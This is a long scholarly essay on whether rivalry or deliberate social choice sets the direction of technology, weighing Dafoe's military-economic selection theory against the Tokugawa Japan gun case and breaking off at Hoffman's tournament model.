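# Rivalry and Deliberate Choice in the Direction of Technology

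## The question, its history and its terms

Historians, sociologists and economists study the direction of technology, meaning which technologies societies end up with, when and in what form, and how far anyone gets to decide. Two weapons show why people disagree about it. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, gave up most of its guns, according to the usual account because its rulers preferred to do without them. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in late May 1998, about two weeks after India had. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, later Pakistan's prime minister, had said in 1965 that if India built the bomb his people would eat grass to get one of their own.

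Scholars who generalise from cases like Pakistan's hold that military and economic rivalry pushes societies toward the same powerful technologies, regardless of their preferences. Others generalise from cases like Japan's and hold that particular groups and institutions shape technologies, and that a society can choose otherwise. The two camps often argue about different things, partly because "direction" has several meanings.

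### Pace, order, design and use

Nuclear energy illustrates all four senses of "direction". Pace is how soon a technology arrives, such as whether a working bomb is built in 1945 or 1960. Order is what the technology comes before or after. The bomb came some years before the first power stations, but it could conceivably have come later. Design is which of several workable forms is adopted. Use is what people do with the technology. A reactor, for example, can power a town or make plutonium.

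A person can be a determinist about one of these and not about another. *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), by the economist Robert Heilbroner, is the best-known modern statement of determinism. Heilbroner was a determinist about order. He argued that the technology of production follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance", in which the steam-mill comes after the hand-mill, hydroelectric power after steam, and nuclear power after electricity, and no society can skip a stage. He was much less strict about use, and thought that whether invention goes into war, farming, industry or the arts depends partly on the rewards a society offers. On design, he conceded that engineers have to allow for how educated the workforce is and what it costs, so a machine reflects social relations as much as it shapes them. He also admitted that some societies hardly pursue new technology at all, for reasons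 nobody understood very well, which leaves much about pace undetermined.

Heilbroner offered three pieces of evidence that technology develops in a fixed order. Inventors working separately often invent the same thing at about the same time, which suggests that they are all working along one frontier of knowledge. Advances mostly come in small steps; nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700. He also ventured that many scientists could say in general terms what technology would be capable of in twenty-five or even fifty years. He saw two constraints behind this evidence, the stock of knowledge and what he called material competence. Hero of Alexandria built a steam-driven toy in antiquity, but an economical steam engine needs large iron cylinders cast with tolerable accuracy, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton had trouble fitting piston to cylinder even in the eighteenth century.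 Such an engine also needs other industries that can adapt to it, and enough accumulated capital to support them.

The constraints are the strong part of the case, but they support a weaker conclusion than he wanted. Physics and metallurgy rule out a great many histories but leave more than one possible, because they only require some things to come before others. Mathematically, this is a partial order, which usually allows many different sequences. The bomb and the nuclear power station, for example, both needed the discovery of fission, but neither needed the other.

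The argument from simultaneous invention has a similar weakness. Heilbroner quotes a tally by S. C. Gilfillan, a sociologist of invention, who counted 21 basically different means of flying, four ways to make uranium explosive and 20 or 30 ways to control birth. Heilbroner took this clustering as a sign that inventions do not arrive at random. That inference is reasonable, but with 21 ways to fly, the arrival of flight can be quite predictable while the design of the flying machine remains undetermined. The argument from prediction is the weakest of the three, and Heilbroner himself cites a catalogue of embarrassing forecasts. He knew of no empirical studies on the question and claimed only a prima facie case.

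### From the hand-mill to the 1980s

Heilbroner was answering Karl Marx, who wrote in *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847) that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. According to the publisher's account of *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith, 1994), a collection of thirteen essays, Marx's remark launched the modern debate and Heilbroner's article renewed it among historians of technology.

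The remark has problems as history. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie points to work by the medievalist Marc Bloch which suggests that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills because they could extract more in dues from central water mills. On that account, the lords already existed and favoured the mill that suited them. Heilbroner questioned the claim about the steam-mill, because the Soviet Union ran on much the same machinery as the capitalist countries and called itself socialist. He thought Marx would have been nearer the truth if he had said that the steam-mill gives you the industrial *manager*, since a factory needs workers who turn up on a strict schedule and somebody to supervise them, whoever owns it.

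The French sociologist Jacques Ellul was one of two twentieth-century critics who moved the argument away from particular machines. He wrote about "technique", which he defined, in a passage Shaw Garlock quotes in *Contemporary Approaches for the Study of Technology and Society*, as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute" efficiency. The term covers office procedures as well as lathes. This definition explains Ellul's pessimism, because if people judge every method by efficiency alone, one method is best at any given moment and there is nothing left to choose.

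Lewis Mumford, an American historian and critic, shared much of the gloom but saw a different cause. In *Technics and Civilization* (1934) he argued that habits such as the timed day of the monastery prepared Europe for the machine long before the steam engine. He later wrote of the "megamachine", a hierarchy that organises human beings as if they were parts, and traced it to the builders of the pyramids. Mumford's first great machine was therefore a political arrangement, and he thought people could withdraw from it. Determinism does not have to be gloomy. Swer (2023), in *‘Blessed are the breadmakers … ’*, distinguishes a critical variety from an optimistic one, which expects technology to improve society, and counts present-day cyber-utopianism as optimistic.

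The medievalist Lynn White is the most instructive figure here, since readers have taken him both ways. *Determined disjunction* (2019) summarises a chapter of his *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962) as saying that the stirrup revolutionised mounted combat and hence the feudal system, which sounds like fairly strong determinism. Yet in the same book White wrote that a new device merely opens a door and does not compel anyone to enter. He also observed that the Anglo-Saxons had the stirrup, failed to rebuild their way of fighting around it, and suffered for that when the Normans came. Nobody compelled the Anglo-Saxons to change how they fought, but their neighbours changed, and the result for the Anglo-Saxons was much the same as if they had had no choice.

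In the 1980s a group of sociologists and historians rejected the picture of technology as an outside force. These social constructivists explain a technology's design and success by the groups that interpreted, funded, built and used it. *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* calls their models of technological change arguably the most influential in the field, and lists among their findings that innovation does not run in a straight line from theory to application to introduction. Their work mostly concerns design. It leaves Heilbroner's claim about order largely intact and does little to explain what happens to a society whose rival adopts a technology first.

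### What people have meant by determinism

Technological determinism is best understood as a family of views that stress technology's independence from human intentions and its power to shape society. These are separate claims, since someone could believe that the car remade the city and also that legislators and firms could have given us a different car.

Writers usually divide technological determinism into hard and soft versions. Hard determinism holds that technology develops by its own logic and society adjusts, which leaves little room for choice. Soft determinism treats technology as a powerful influence that works alongside others and responds to them. William James coined the term "soft determinism" in the 1880s as a complaint about philosophers who conceded determinism and went on talking about freedom. Heilbroner used it without irony for his own position. The soft version can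 become too easy to agree with, since almost nobody denies that technology matters somewhat. A soft determinist should therefore explain how much it matters and through what mechanism.

Bruce Bimber, a political scientist, made a finer division in an essay in Smith's collection. He found three senses of the word in use:

- **Nomological.** Given the laws of nature and the technology a society already has, only one course of development is possible, whatever people want.
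- **Normative.** People have accepted efficiency and productivity as their standards so completely that technology escapes political and ethical judgment.
- **Unintended consequences.** Technologies have effects that nobody planned and nobody can fully control.

Bimber thought that only the nomological sense deserves the name "technological determinism". The normative sense is about people's values, which could change, and unplanned effects follow from laws and wars as well as from machines. Few of the writers above clearly meet his strict test. Ellul best fits the normative sense. Heilbroner's account of the order of inventions comes close to the nomological sense, but it applies only to societies that want productive technology, so it still depends on a human preference.

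The term "technological determinism" has many meanings. To study how scholars use it, the political scientist Allan Dafoe searched Google Scholar for the phrase within three leading journals of science and technology studies and took the 20 highest-ranked results from each, 60 in all. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), he concluded that the phrase is used mainly by critics to dismiss a claim. The sample is small and comes from one field. Economists and military historians, who might use the phrase differently, seldom publish in those journals. The phrase's bad reputation also doesn't show that the view behind it is false.

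The critics' hostility is partly moral. The sociologist Sally Wyatt, quoted in STS Infrastructures' *What three (or more) quotes capture the critical import of the text?* (2019), objects that determinism leaves no space for human choice and "absolves us from responsibility for the technologies we make and use". The objection is a reason to hope determinism is false, and perhaps to be careful about spreading it, but it isn't evidence against it. Wyatt doesn't treat the objection as a refutation either, and she adds that her colleagues cannot ignore determinism in the hope that it will disappear.

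### Influence, choice and inevitability

Constructivists have repeatedly shown that people shape technology, but this does not establish that societies choose their technologies. Social influence is any effect of people's actions, prices, habits and institutions on a technology. Deliberate social choice is much narrower, and requires a collective such as a legislature, a profession, a treaty body or an electorate to intentionally make a decision about the technology.

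Heilbroner describes a case in which deliberate choice and unplanned conditions both played a part. Manufacture with interchangeable parts appeared in France and then independently in England, but did not become established in either country. It succeeded in the United States, which he attributes mainly to government support and to a society with high labour costs and no guild traditions. The government support was something like a deliberate choice, but no American legislature made labour expensive in order to get gunsmiths to standardise their parts.

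The historian Leo Marx, in a passage that The New Atlantis quotes, criticizes the common claim that the cotton-picking machine transformed the southern economy and sent black farm workers to northern cities. He says that making the machine the subject of the verb diverts attention from the social and political relations that caused the upheaval. He is right about the grammar, and the upheaval was social, since landowners bought the machines and workers lost their living. But nobody chose the migration that resulted, either individually or through a decision by the South or the country as a whole.

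Langdon Winner, in *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), compares technical innovations to legislative acts because both set a framework that people live under for generations. Yet while bills are debated and voted on, Winner complains that new technologies are usually discussed only in terms of efficiency and risk. Governments have occasionally tried to do better. In October 1972, the US government created an Office of Technology Assessment to advise Congress. White (1974), in *Technology Assessment from the Stance of a Medieval Historian*, reads this as a sign of an ambivalence toward engineering that had been rare in the West for a thousand years. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995. Dotson (2015) connects the weakness of such efforts to the belief that technologies are unavoidable, which gives citizens little reason to demand a say in them. He extends the worry to "permissionless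 innovation", a slogan popular among Silicon Valley libertarians.

It also matters who chooses, because "society chose" often means that only some people in it did. The lords who tried to suppress hand-mills acted deliberately, and so did the shoguns, but the peasants had no vote in either case.

People regularly call a technology "inevitable" when they mean only that it is likely under present incentives. Let *a* be anything people could realistically do about a technology *T*, such as passing a law, signing a treaty or withdrawing a subsidy, and let *P(T | a)* be the probability that *T* arrives if they do it. *T* is inevitable if *P(T | a)* is close to 1 for every available *a*. It is likely under present incentives if the probability is close to 1 when we carry on as we are. Evidence that firms and governments are now investing heavily in *T* supports the weaker claim, but it has almost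 no bearing on inevitability, which depends on what would happen if somebody changed the incentives.

If a technology has a constant 5 percent chance of arriving in any year, it has about a 40 percent chance of arriving within ten years and a better than 99 percent chance within a hundred. Someone can therefore regard its eventual arrival as all but certain and still think the timing is well worth fighting over, which makes them a determinist about arrival but not about pace.

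Heilbroner himself came close to the weaker claim. He called determinism the problem of a particular epoch, in which market competition and organised science had unleashed technical change while the agencies that might guide it were still rudimentary. He wrote that it would remain a problem until there was far more public control over technology than existed in 1967. So the force he described depends on institutions, and different institutions could weaken it.

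Rivalry makes that harder, because one society's incentives depend partly on what another does. This is the starting point of what Dafoe calls military-economic adaptationism, the view that war and economic competition select which technologies spread. In May 1998 Pakistan's government could decide what Pakistan did, but it could do very little about the nuclear tests India had already carried out. If each government could have trusted the other to keep a bargain, the two together would have had more options than either had alone. States acting together may be able to do without a weapon that is nearly unavoidable for each of them individually.

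## How competition selects among technologies

Lynn White's remark that a new device merely opens a door has become a standard quotation against determinism. In a February 2025 interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Allan Dafoe agreed with the remark but added that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". A group can ignore a new technology. But once another group gains an advantage from it, Dafoe argued, competitive pressure eventually forces everyone else to either adopt the technology or lose resources to the group that did.

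Dafoe worked this out in his 2015 article, where he sought a mechanism that would make technological determinism respectable. Ellul and Mumford had written about technique and the machine almost as if they had a will of their own. Constructivists reasonably answered that when they look closely at how a technology developed, they find people with interests and ideas, not a machine acting on its own. Dafoe therefore had to explain how people could make every decision and still have little control over the result.

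### The steps of the argument

His explanation has the same structure as Darwin's. Societies differ in the technologies they use and in how they organise themselves to use them, and some of these arrangements spread faster than others. The machines and institutions in an arrangement spread together, as with the Normans' stirrup and their way of fighting with it. An arrangement can spread because its users conquer or outgrow their neighbours, or because the neighbours copy it.

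Dafoe expects this process to override what people would otherwise prefer only under three conditions:

- The groups compete intensely, in war or trade, and for a long time.
- Technology makes new arrangements possible.
- Some of the new arrangements give their users a military or economic advantage.

When one of these conditions fails, preference and accident have more influence. For example, countries still drive on different sides of the road because neither side makes a country noticeably richer or harder to invade.

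Where all these conditions hold, Dafoe expects the advantageous arrangements to become more common relative to the others (differential proliferation). He also expects adaptation, in which the surviving societies come to look designed for war and trade, even where nobody designed them. Long-run trends, such as ever larger states or heavier guns, appear only if competition also keeps rewarding the same trait.

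That restriction on trends matters because competition often rewards different things in different places. *War, Interaction Capacity and the Structures of State Systems* models rivalry among states and finds that it produces large, decentralised empires in low-density systems and large, centralised states in high-density ones, provided that independence is worth having. The model supports predicting that war makes states bigger, but not that it makes them more centralised. What markets reward also varies. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) points out that the economic value of an extra capability can change with the application and the selection environment, even when its measured performance stays the same.

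A trend can also end. In *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution* (2025), simulated societies keep whichever changes make their technology better at exploiting their surroundings, and in the vast majority of cases they exhaust their resources and stop developing. A society can beat all its neighbours and still fail because it cannot sustain itself. Dafoe allowed for something like this in his thesis, where he placed environmental selection above military and economic selection.

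### Rivals who adapt too

Adaptation in war and markets differs from other kinds because opponents respond. A village in a cold climate can stop improving its houses once they are warm enough, because better houses don't make the winters colder. A fortress is strong enough only until the neighbours acquire better cannon. Relative performance decides who wins, so a state or firm can never safely stop improving.

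So a technology can also spread while making nearly everyone worse off. If two states each spend a tenth of their output on new artillery, both become poorer and neither becomes safer, but neither can safely stop unless the other does. MacInnes and colleagues (2024), whom *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) quotes, argue that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". They add that a seemingly beneficial invention may lower well-being by making inegalitarian states more competitive.

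Farming may be the oldest example. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that health and welfare probably fell for the median person between the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Farming peoples may have outnumbered their neighbours and taken their land, whether or not the typical farmer ate better than the typical forager. That would make the decline much easier to explain than if history were simply the sum of what people tried to achieve.

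### How long selection takes

Some arithmetic makes the conditions about intensity and duration more concrete. Suppose that 1 percent of a population belongs to groups with a new arrangement, and that these groups grow 2 percent a year relative to the rest. If *p* is the adopters' share of the population, their odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), the ratio of adopters to non-adopters. The odds multiply by 1.02 every year, so after *t* years

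odds(*t*) = odds(0) × 1.02^*t*.

For a technology's share to rise from 1 percent to 99 percent, the odds have to rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. With an advantage of 2 percent a year, that takes ln(9,801)/ln(1.02), or about 464 years. With an advantage of 10 percent a year, it takes about 96 years.

| Adopters' advantage per year | Years to go from 1% to 99% | Share after 50 years, starting at 1% |
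|---|---|---|
| 1% | 924 | 1.6% |
| 2% | 464 | 2.6% |
| 5% | 188 | 10% |
| 10% | 96 | 54% |

The intensity of competition therefore changes the length of a transition by centuries. Duration matters just as much, because a 2 percent advantage has almost no effect in fifty years. Military advantages may also matter only during wars. If the 2 percent advantage operates in one year out of ten, the same transition takes more than 4,500 years, long enough for a society to follow its own preferences for most of recorded history.

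Many technologies have spread much faster than that, probably because people copied them. If the 2 percent advantage remains and 5 percent of the remaining non-adopters also copy the newcomers each year, the transition takes about 69 years. With the same copying and no growth advantage, it takes about 90, so most of the speed in this example comes from copying. Much of the argument for the selection account therefore depends on why people copy. If they copy because they fear what a rival will do to them, competition is still the cause, but they might also copy for profit or prestige.

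Assuming a constant advantage is a simplification that favors the new technology. *A memory-based three-state model of competing technology adoption* (2026) describes a regime, taken from work by Adner and Kapoor, in which an old technology and a new one both hold a substantial part of the market for a long time. Some users also keep both. If the advantage shrinks to nothing once half the population has adopted, the adopters' share stops growing at half, and the takeover that would have taken 464 years never finishes.

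### Adapting before the defeat

Dafoe's account of copying relies on what he calls vicarious selection, an idea he takes from Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer and historian of technology. Aircraft designers, for example, test models in a wind tunnel as a substitute for real flight, so they can discard bad wing shapes before anyone builds or flies an aeroplane with them.

Governments and firms use war games and sales forecasts to predict how they would fare against rivals. Suppose a general staff concludes that its army would lose to a neighbour's, and the government re-equips it, although no battle has taken place and nobody has forced the decision. The government might never have debated the matter if it had expected no war, but the deliberation was real. A historian who goes through the papers will find an argument among ministers, a persuasive memorandum and perhaps a close vote,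 all of which look like free choice.

The same papers allow a different reading, as Dafoe admits. An ideology of capitalism or of military greatness may have driven the decision, and the ministers would have wanted the new guns even without the threat. If the neighbour disarms while the ideology stays the same, interest in the guns should fade if the threat drove the decision, but continue if the ideology did. To test this, historians would need cases in which threat and ideology changed separately, and these are not common.

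The philosopher Daniel Little describes another possibility in *Technological Inevitability* (2008), while setting out the logic behind Marx's supposed determinism. A new technology creates opportunities for better products or more productive farming, and some people notice them and invest. Some attempts fail, but others succeed, so over time people realise much of the technology's potential. Its spread would look inevitable even without a rival. Opportunity should lead even societies with nothing to fear from their neighbours to adopt a technology, whereas vicarious selection should mainly affect societies that are worried about their neighbours.

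Vicarious selection, in which societies adapt to the competition they expect, can mislead. A general staff that overrates its neighbour will adapt to a competition that exists only in its plans, and the neighbour may then respond to the adaptation. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, observes that soldiers and political leaders often see technology as transformative. If they see it that way too readily, vicarious selection will push societies toward weapons that actual competition would not have favoured. Because this pressure depends on beliefs that may be wrong, a government's claim that it has no choice should be treated as a forecast and checked.

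Selection can also work without foresight. Bagg's *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?* describes an argument by the economist Armen Alchian, who thought it unrealistic to assume that executives are generally rational and well informed. Firms that happen on an efficient way of organising themselves survive and grow, and others imitate them, even if nobody knows which feature made them succeed. The survivors then appear to have planned their success. This blind selection needs losers, usually many, whereas vicarious selection can work with none, which makes it faster and much harder to detect.

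### What each scale of study can show

In 1988 the historian Thomas Misa surveyed a decade of writing about technology and found scholars badly divided. Business historians who stressed technology's part in creating the modern corporation were at one pole, and labour historians who described workers blunting or rejecting what managers tried to introduce were at the other. Misa's main argument was that the division followed the scale of the study. He held that authors who took a macro perspective gave the machine a causal role in history, while those who worked at the micro level did not and could not.

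Dafoe thinks this pattern is robust, and he bases his reconciliation with constructivism on it. Both sides may be right, each at its own scale. In one of his analogies, drivers in traffic decide when to brake and which lane to take, and if interviewed they would talk about errands and bad moods. An engineer who counts cars can still predict roughly when the evening jam will form. In another, some scientists studying the motion of water show that wind makes ripples, and others show that thrown rocks make waves. A third, eccentric scientist reports that the water level follows the Moon. The others would be wrong to dismiss the report just because nobody can yet explain how the Moon affects the water.

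In economics, Gary Becker showed that the law of demand can follow from budget limits and purely random choices, as a review of Jon Elster's *Explaining Social Behavior* recounts. If households with 100 dollars each split the money at random between apples and other things, they spend an average of 50 dollars on apples. That buys 50 apples at a dollar each, but only 25 if the price doubles. Purchases fall because the households can afford fewer apples, even though none of them decided to respond to the price, so interviews would not reveal a reason for the fall.

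The figures for the 2 percent advantage support the same conclusion. A researcher who carefully studied fifty years of archives, during which the adopters' share rises only from 1 percent to 2.6 percent, would see many people arguing and choosing but almost no selection. The near-total replacement would be clear in five centuries of data, though the arguments would not appear there. Dafoe made a similar point about war, which is everywhere in history at the macro scale but rare in the daily life that ethnographers study.

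But the dependence on scale is also a problem for determinists. If historians find determinism whenever they take a broad enough view, the broad view may be producing the finding. Misa leaned toward this explanation, writing that historians and others decide how far technology acts as an independent force. In *Findings follow framings* (2009), he called for strategies for moving between micro, meso and macro levels within the same inquiry. Brey (2003) thought the levels were difficult to link, and saw this as the main obstacle to joining technology studies with theories of modernity. The theory that the Moon causes tides was eventually accepted because somebody supplied a mechanism and the tide tables were accurate. Dafoe has supplied a mechanism for determinism, but historians have no comparable predictions to test it against.

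### Where the pressure is strongest

Dafoe ranks kinds of competition by how deterministic they are, from war between groups that share no norms, the most deterministic, to market competition under law, the least. In such a war, groups can use any method that works and the losers may lose everything, so military effectiveness overrides nearly every other consideration. In a market, the law determines which advantages count. A factory that saves money by dumping waste in the river would beat its cleaner competitors in an unregulated market, but heavy enough fines make dumping a losing strategy, even though the firms compete as hard as before.

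This is the most useful part of the theory for anyone who hopes to choose, because it suggests changing the competition when nobody can withdraw from it. But selection happens at several levels, and a choice made at one level lasts only if it survives competition at the level above. Markets operate within states, and states compete with each other with no government above them. If a legislature forbids a profitable technology, its country may fall behind one that allows it. Dafoe mentions Britain's local electricity systems, which suited British ideas of local democracy until war made them too expensive.

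Much of this argument resembles Kenneth Waltz's structural realism in international relations. Waltz argued that states have to look after themselves because no authority will do it for them, that those that do it badly suffer, and that the others tend to imitate the most successful. He used the argument mainly to explain why the balance of power keeps recurring, whereas Dafoe wants to explain change in a particular direction. Waltz also remarked in 1979 that few states die, while many firms do. Elimination therefore cannot explain much among modern states, and most of the explanation has to be imitation. Alexander Wendt accordingly treats natural selection and cultural selection as separate processes in *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999).

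Imitation and recognition complicate explanations by selection even for the sovereign state, which looks like a strong case for them. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, argues that sovereign territorial states rationalised their economies and could therefore fight wars better than rival kinds of organisation. He also thinks they benefited from making more credible commitments to one another. If he is right, a state's fitness depended partly on whether other states would deal with it. That kind of fitness depends on norms, which constructivists can study even where selection is at work.

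Dafoe and Waltz both accept that their theories can stop applying. In *Structural Realism After the Cold War*, Waltz (2000) wrote that a theory no longer applies if the conditions it assumes have changed, but he argued that the end of the Cold War had not changed them enough. Dafoe conceded more when his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and that nobody there chooses a housing policy for fear of invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has "declined a lot" and that the world shares a culture far more than it did a century ago. He maintained that the pressure is still there, because a claim that the country is losing ground to an adversary can still motivate domestic reform.

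That last observation is probably true, but it is weaker than Dafoe needs. It shows that politicians and voters respond to the idea of competition, but not that a country would lose anything by ignoring it. A rich nuclear power in a friendly region might often lose nothing. Under Dafoe's own conditions, his theory should explain more about 1700 than about most peacetime policy today, though it should still apply to the technologies that governments seriously expect to decide a war.

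### Testing a theory of selection

Critics charge that theories like this one explain everything after the fact. If a state adopts the tank, defenders can say that competition forced it to. If a state refuses the tank and collapses, they can say that it lost out to competitors. If it refuses the tank and does well, they can say that the competition wasn't intense enough or hasn't gone on long enough. The arithmetic above makes this problem worse, since a defender who assumes a 2 percent advantage can always say that its effect will take another two centuries to appear.

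The complaint belongs to an older argument about functional explanation, which explains a practice by the good it does. In *Functional Explanation and Evolutionary Social Science*, Kincaid gives the examples of Durkheim's claim that the division of labour exists to promote social solidarity and Marx's claim that the state serves the ruling class. Such claims are suspicious because nobody need have had the purpose in question. Elster, the best-known critic, objected that a benefit explains nothing until somebody shows the mechanism by which it keeps the practice going. In *Explaining Social Behavior* he also criticized researchers who find a statistical pattern, look for a causal story to fit it, and then write as if they had started from the story. Anyone who starts with a list of successful technologies and asks what advantage each conferred is doing much the same.

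Defenders of functional explanation have accepted Elster's demand for mechanisms and tried to meet it. The review of his book describes functional explanations as common and powerful when they include a feedback loop through which a practice's effects help reproduce it. Schwartz (1993) goes further and holds that Elster's insistence on mechanisms is a better foundation for functional explanation than the approach of G. A. Cohen, the Marxist philosopher who defended such explanations. Dafoe's theory has a feedback loop. An arrangement gives its users an advantage, the advantage lets them expand or attracts imitators, and the arrangement becomes more common. The general objection therefore fails against Dafoe, but he must still show the loop at work in each case, including that the losers lost because they lacked the arrangement.

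Partial copying makes it harder to tell which traits helped a group succeed. Santana, Patel, Chang and colleagues (2016), in a comment on cultural group selection, point out that less successful groups usually adopt only some of a successful group's traits, and that selection between groups might not explain which ones. Their example is religious syncretism, but the problem is general. A defeated country might copy the victor's rifles, uniforms and legal code, though perhaps only the rifles had much to do with the victory. An observer who treats everything that spread as an adaptation could wrongly conclude that the uniforms helped too.

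Bagg's criticism is more practical. He grants for the sake of argument that every social practice is an adaptation, but doubts that this would help social scientists much. Biologists can concentrate on a few constant pressures, such as finding food and avoiding predators, but cultural practices face far more pressures, and social scientists usually cannot run experiments to separate them. Where the evidence is good, the conclusion tends to be something everybody already knew. Wiblin similarly told Dafoe that his theory seemed in a sense very obvious.

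Bagg makes exceptions, however, for the cases Dafoe cares about most. He accepts that irrigation and horseback riding helped the groups that had them to grow, and that effective weapons spread around the world through recurring arms races. He also says that pressures involving food, fertility and coercion are always active, though they may matter less in the modern era. Bagg's objection is much stronger against what Dafoe calls sociotechnical selectionism, the general theory that includes military-economic adaptationism and constructivist theories as special cases. In the general theory, anything can select among technologies, including fashion and law. It is hard to imagine a history that would contradict this theory, so it is more useful as a vocabulary for describing technological change than as a hypothesis.

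Dafoe tries to keep the narrower theory falsifiable by stating in advance the conditions under which it should hold and by naming what does the selecting. The conditions help only if somebody measures them separately from the outcome. Milner and Solstad come close to doing so in *Technological Change and the International System* (2021), a study of how quickly states adopted new technologies over two hundred years. They use the concentration of the international system as a proxy for how hard states compete. States adopted technology faster when the system was less concentrated, changes in concentration came before changes in adoption, and policies to promote adoption accompanied worries about international competition.

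This is good evidence that rivalry affects pace, but weaker evidence about which technologies rivalry favours. Only a few large shifts in the concentration of power occurred in two centuries, and each coincided with many other changes. Walton finds that historians of war, who might be expected to supply more detailed evidence, have generally avoided technological determinism as a category of analysis.

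Dafoe's other safeguard was his choice of case. He chose Tokugawa Japan because it had deliberately gone against what military and economic advantage required. The theory predicted trouble for such a society, so it could fail if the trouble never came. He did not think that trends such as Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, were sufficient evidence, because a trend fits too many explanations.

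## Historical evidence for and against the selection account

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to the Japanese island of Tanegashima in 1543, in the middle of a long civil war. Within a decade or two Japanese gunsmiths were making the weapon themselves, and they soon added improvements such as a waterproof cover that let soldiers fire in the rain (Kirkus Reviews, 1979). In 1575 the warlord Oda Nobunaga used massed gunners at Nagashino to defeat a rival clan famous for its cavalry. Up to this point the history fits Dafoe's theory, since dozens of lords were fighting for survival and a new weapon that gave an advantage spread quickly.

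Toyotomi Hideyoshi completed the unification of Japan in 1590, and Tokugawa Ieyasu became shogun in 1603. After a large revolt in 1637–8, the country had more than two centuries of peace. Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the Japanese gave up firearms in this period and returned to the sword. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, a blog post by lupusyonderboy that draws on Perrin, reports that orders for guns fell to 35 in some years and 250 in others for most of the eighteenth century. At that rate, gunsmiths would have needed more than thirty years to arm the 10,000 gunners Perrin says Nobunaga had at Nagashino.

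Dafoe told 80,000 Hours much the same story, saying that the shogunate gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns until the Japanese forgot the technology. The arrangement ended when Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived in July 1853 with four warships, two of them steamers, and demanded that Japan open to trade. He left white flags so that the Japanese could signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop, and said he would bring more ships when he came back for an answer. He did, and the shogunate signed a treaty in 1854.

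About fifteen years of upheaval followed, and in 1868 a coalition of domains overthrew the shogunate in the emperor's name. The new Meiji government abolished the domains in 1871, introduced conscription in 1873 and sent officials abroad to study Western industry, law and armies. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

Perrin told the story to show that people can control technology. According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *A Giant Step Back* (1979), he took the Japanese case as proof against the view that once we learn to alter DNA, for instance, we inevitably will. The magazine's reviewer doubted that the example of a closed, peaceful, feudal society could prove so much. Historians of Japan object, more basically, that the events he described didn't happen. lupusyonderboy quotes one of them, Peter Lorge, as writing that Perrin's view was "simply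 wrong".

In *Giving Up the Gun?*, Enomoto (2018) draws on Japanese historians such as Hisashi Fujiki and Kouichi Takei to set out the case against Perrin. Hideyoshi's "sword hunt" of 1588 ordered villagers to hand over all weapons, including firearms, but its second article mentioned only swords. In practice officials mostly cared about who carried swords, because a pair of swords marked a man as a warrior. They let villagers keep guns to shoot boar, deer and other pests.

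Japanese villagers kept many firearms. In the main parts of the Kumamoto domain, they owned 1,630 in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 by 1836. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers owned more than 1,000 guns, while the warriors owned 200. After the revolt of 1637–8, one lord confiscated 324 firearms from the surviving rebels in his territory, but his replacement returned them the following year.

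So the claim that Japan forgot the technology is wrong. But these figures count guns, most of them for hunting, and don't show that anyone improved them. Japan kept the gun but stopped improving it as a weapon of war. Between 1600 and 1850, European armies went from matchlocks to flintlocks and then to percussion rifles, while Japanese gunsmiths went on making matchlocks. Perrin's anecdote that a shogun showed no interest in a Dutch gift of flintlock pistols could be true even if his thesis is false.

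This revision helps Dafoe because an absence of war explains the facts better than reverence for the sword does. The shogunate had ended the competition among the lords that his theory depends on. The sea kept out foreign rivals, as Rob Wiblin pointed out to him in the interview; a state on the Asian steppe would not have had two centuries of peace. But the revision also makes the case a weaker test than Dafoe supposed, because a ruler with no enemies who doesn't pay for better guns hasn't acted against military advantage.

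The evidence best supports the last part of his story. Japanese leaders changed course under a threat that everyone could see, and the timing suggests they acted out of fear rather than to follow fashion. News that Britain had beaten China in the Opium War reached Japan in the early 1840s. In 1850, three years before Perry arrived, the Saga domain built a furnace for casting iron cannon. The samurai still ruled and had much the same ideals as in 1800, but the danger had grown. This is fairly close to the kind of case that could show vicarious selection at work.

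Even so, the threat doesn't explain everything the Meiji reformers did. China faced the same navies earlier and reformed more slowly. Japan also rewrote its legal codes, largely because the Western powers would not give up their legal privileges there until it had laws they recognised. Unlike a Prussian-style army, which might have beaten an invader, a civil code depended for its value on what foreign governments thought of it.

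Enomoto's evidence also contains a real case of deliberate choice, though a different one from Perrin's. Nearly every village had guns, and rules and informal agreements controlled how people used them. A shogunal ordinance of 1610 forbade villagers to use bows, spears or firearms in disputes over land and water, on pain of death for the whole village. Villages decided who could be trusted with a gun, and in one recorded case took a gun from a man they thought selfish and gave it to somebody else. Lords and villagers also had an informal understanding that neither would shoot at the other, and peasants who brought guns to a protest fired them as signals. This system worked tolerably well until the nineteenth century, when a growing number of landless people, some of them outlaws with illicit guns, began to strain it.

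### Hoffman's tournament

The economic historian Philip Hoffman offers a more exact account of why military technology improves in some places and stalls in others. He developed it in a series of papers and in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), and it treats war between rulers as a tournament. Two rulers can compete for a prize worth *P*, such as territory or glory. Each pays a fixed cost *b* to enter, for example to set up a navy or a tax system, and then buys military resources *z* at a cost of *c* per unit. Ruler 1 wins with probability *z*₁/(*z*₁ + *z*₂), so his expected gain is

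*P* · *z*₁/(*z*₁ + *z*₂) − *c*₁*z*₁ − *b*.

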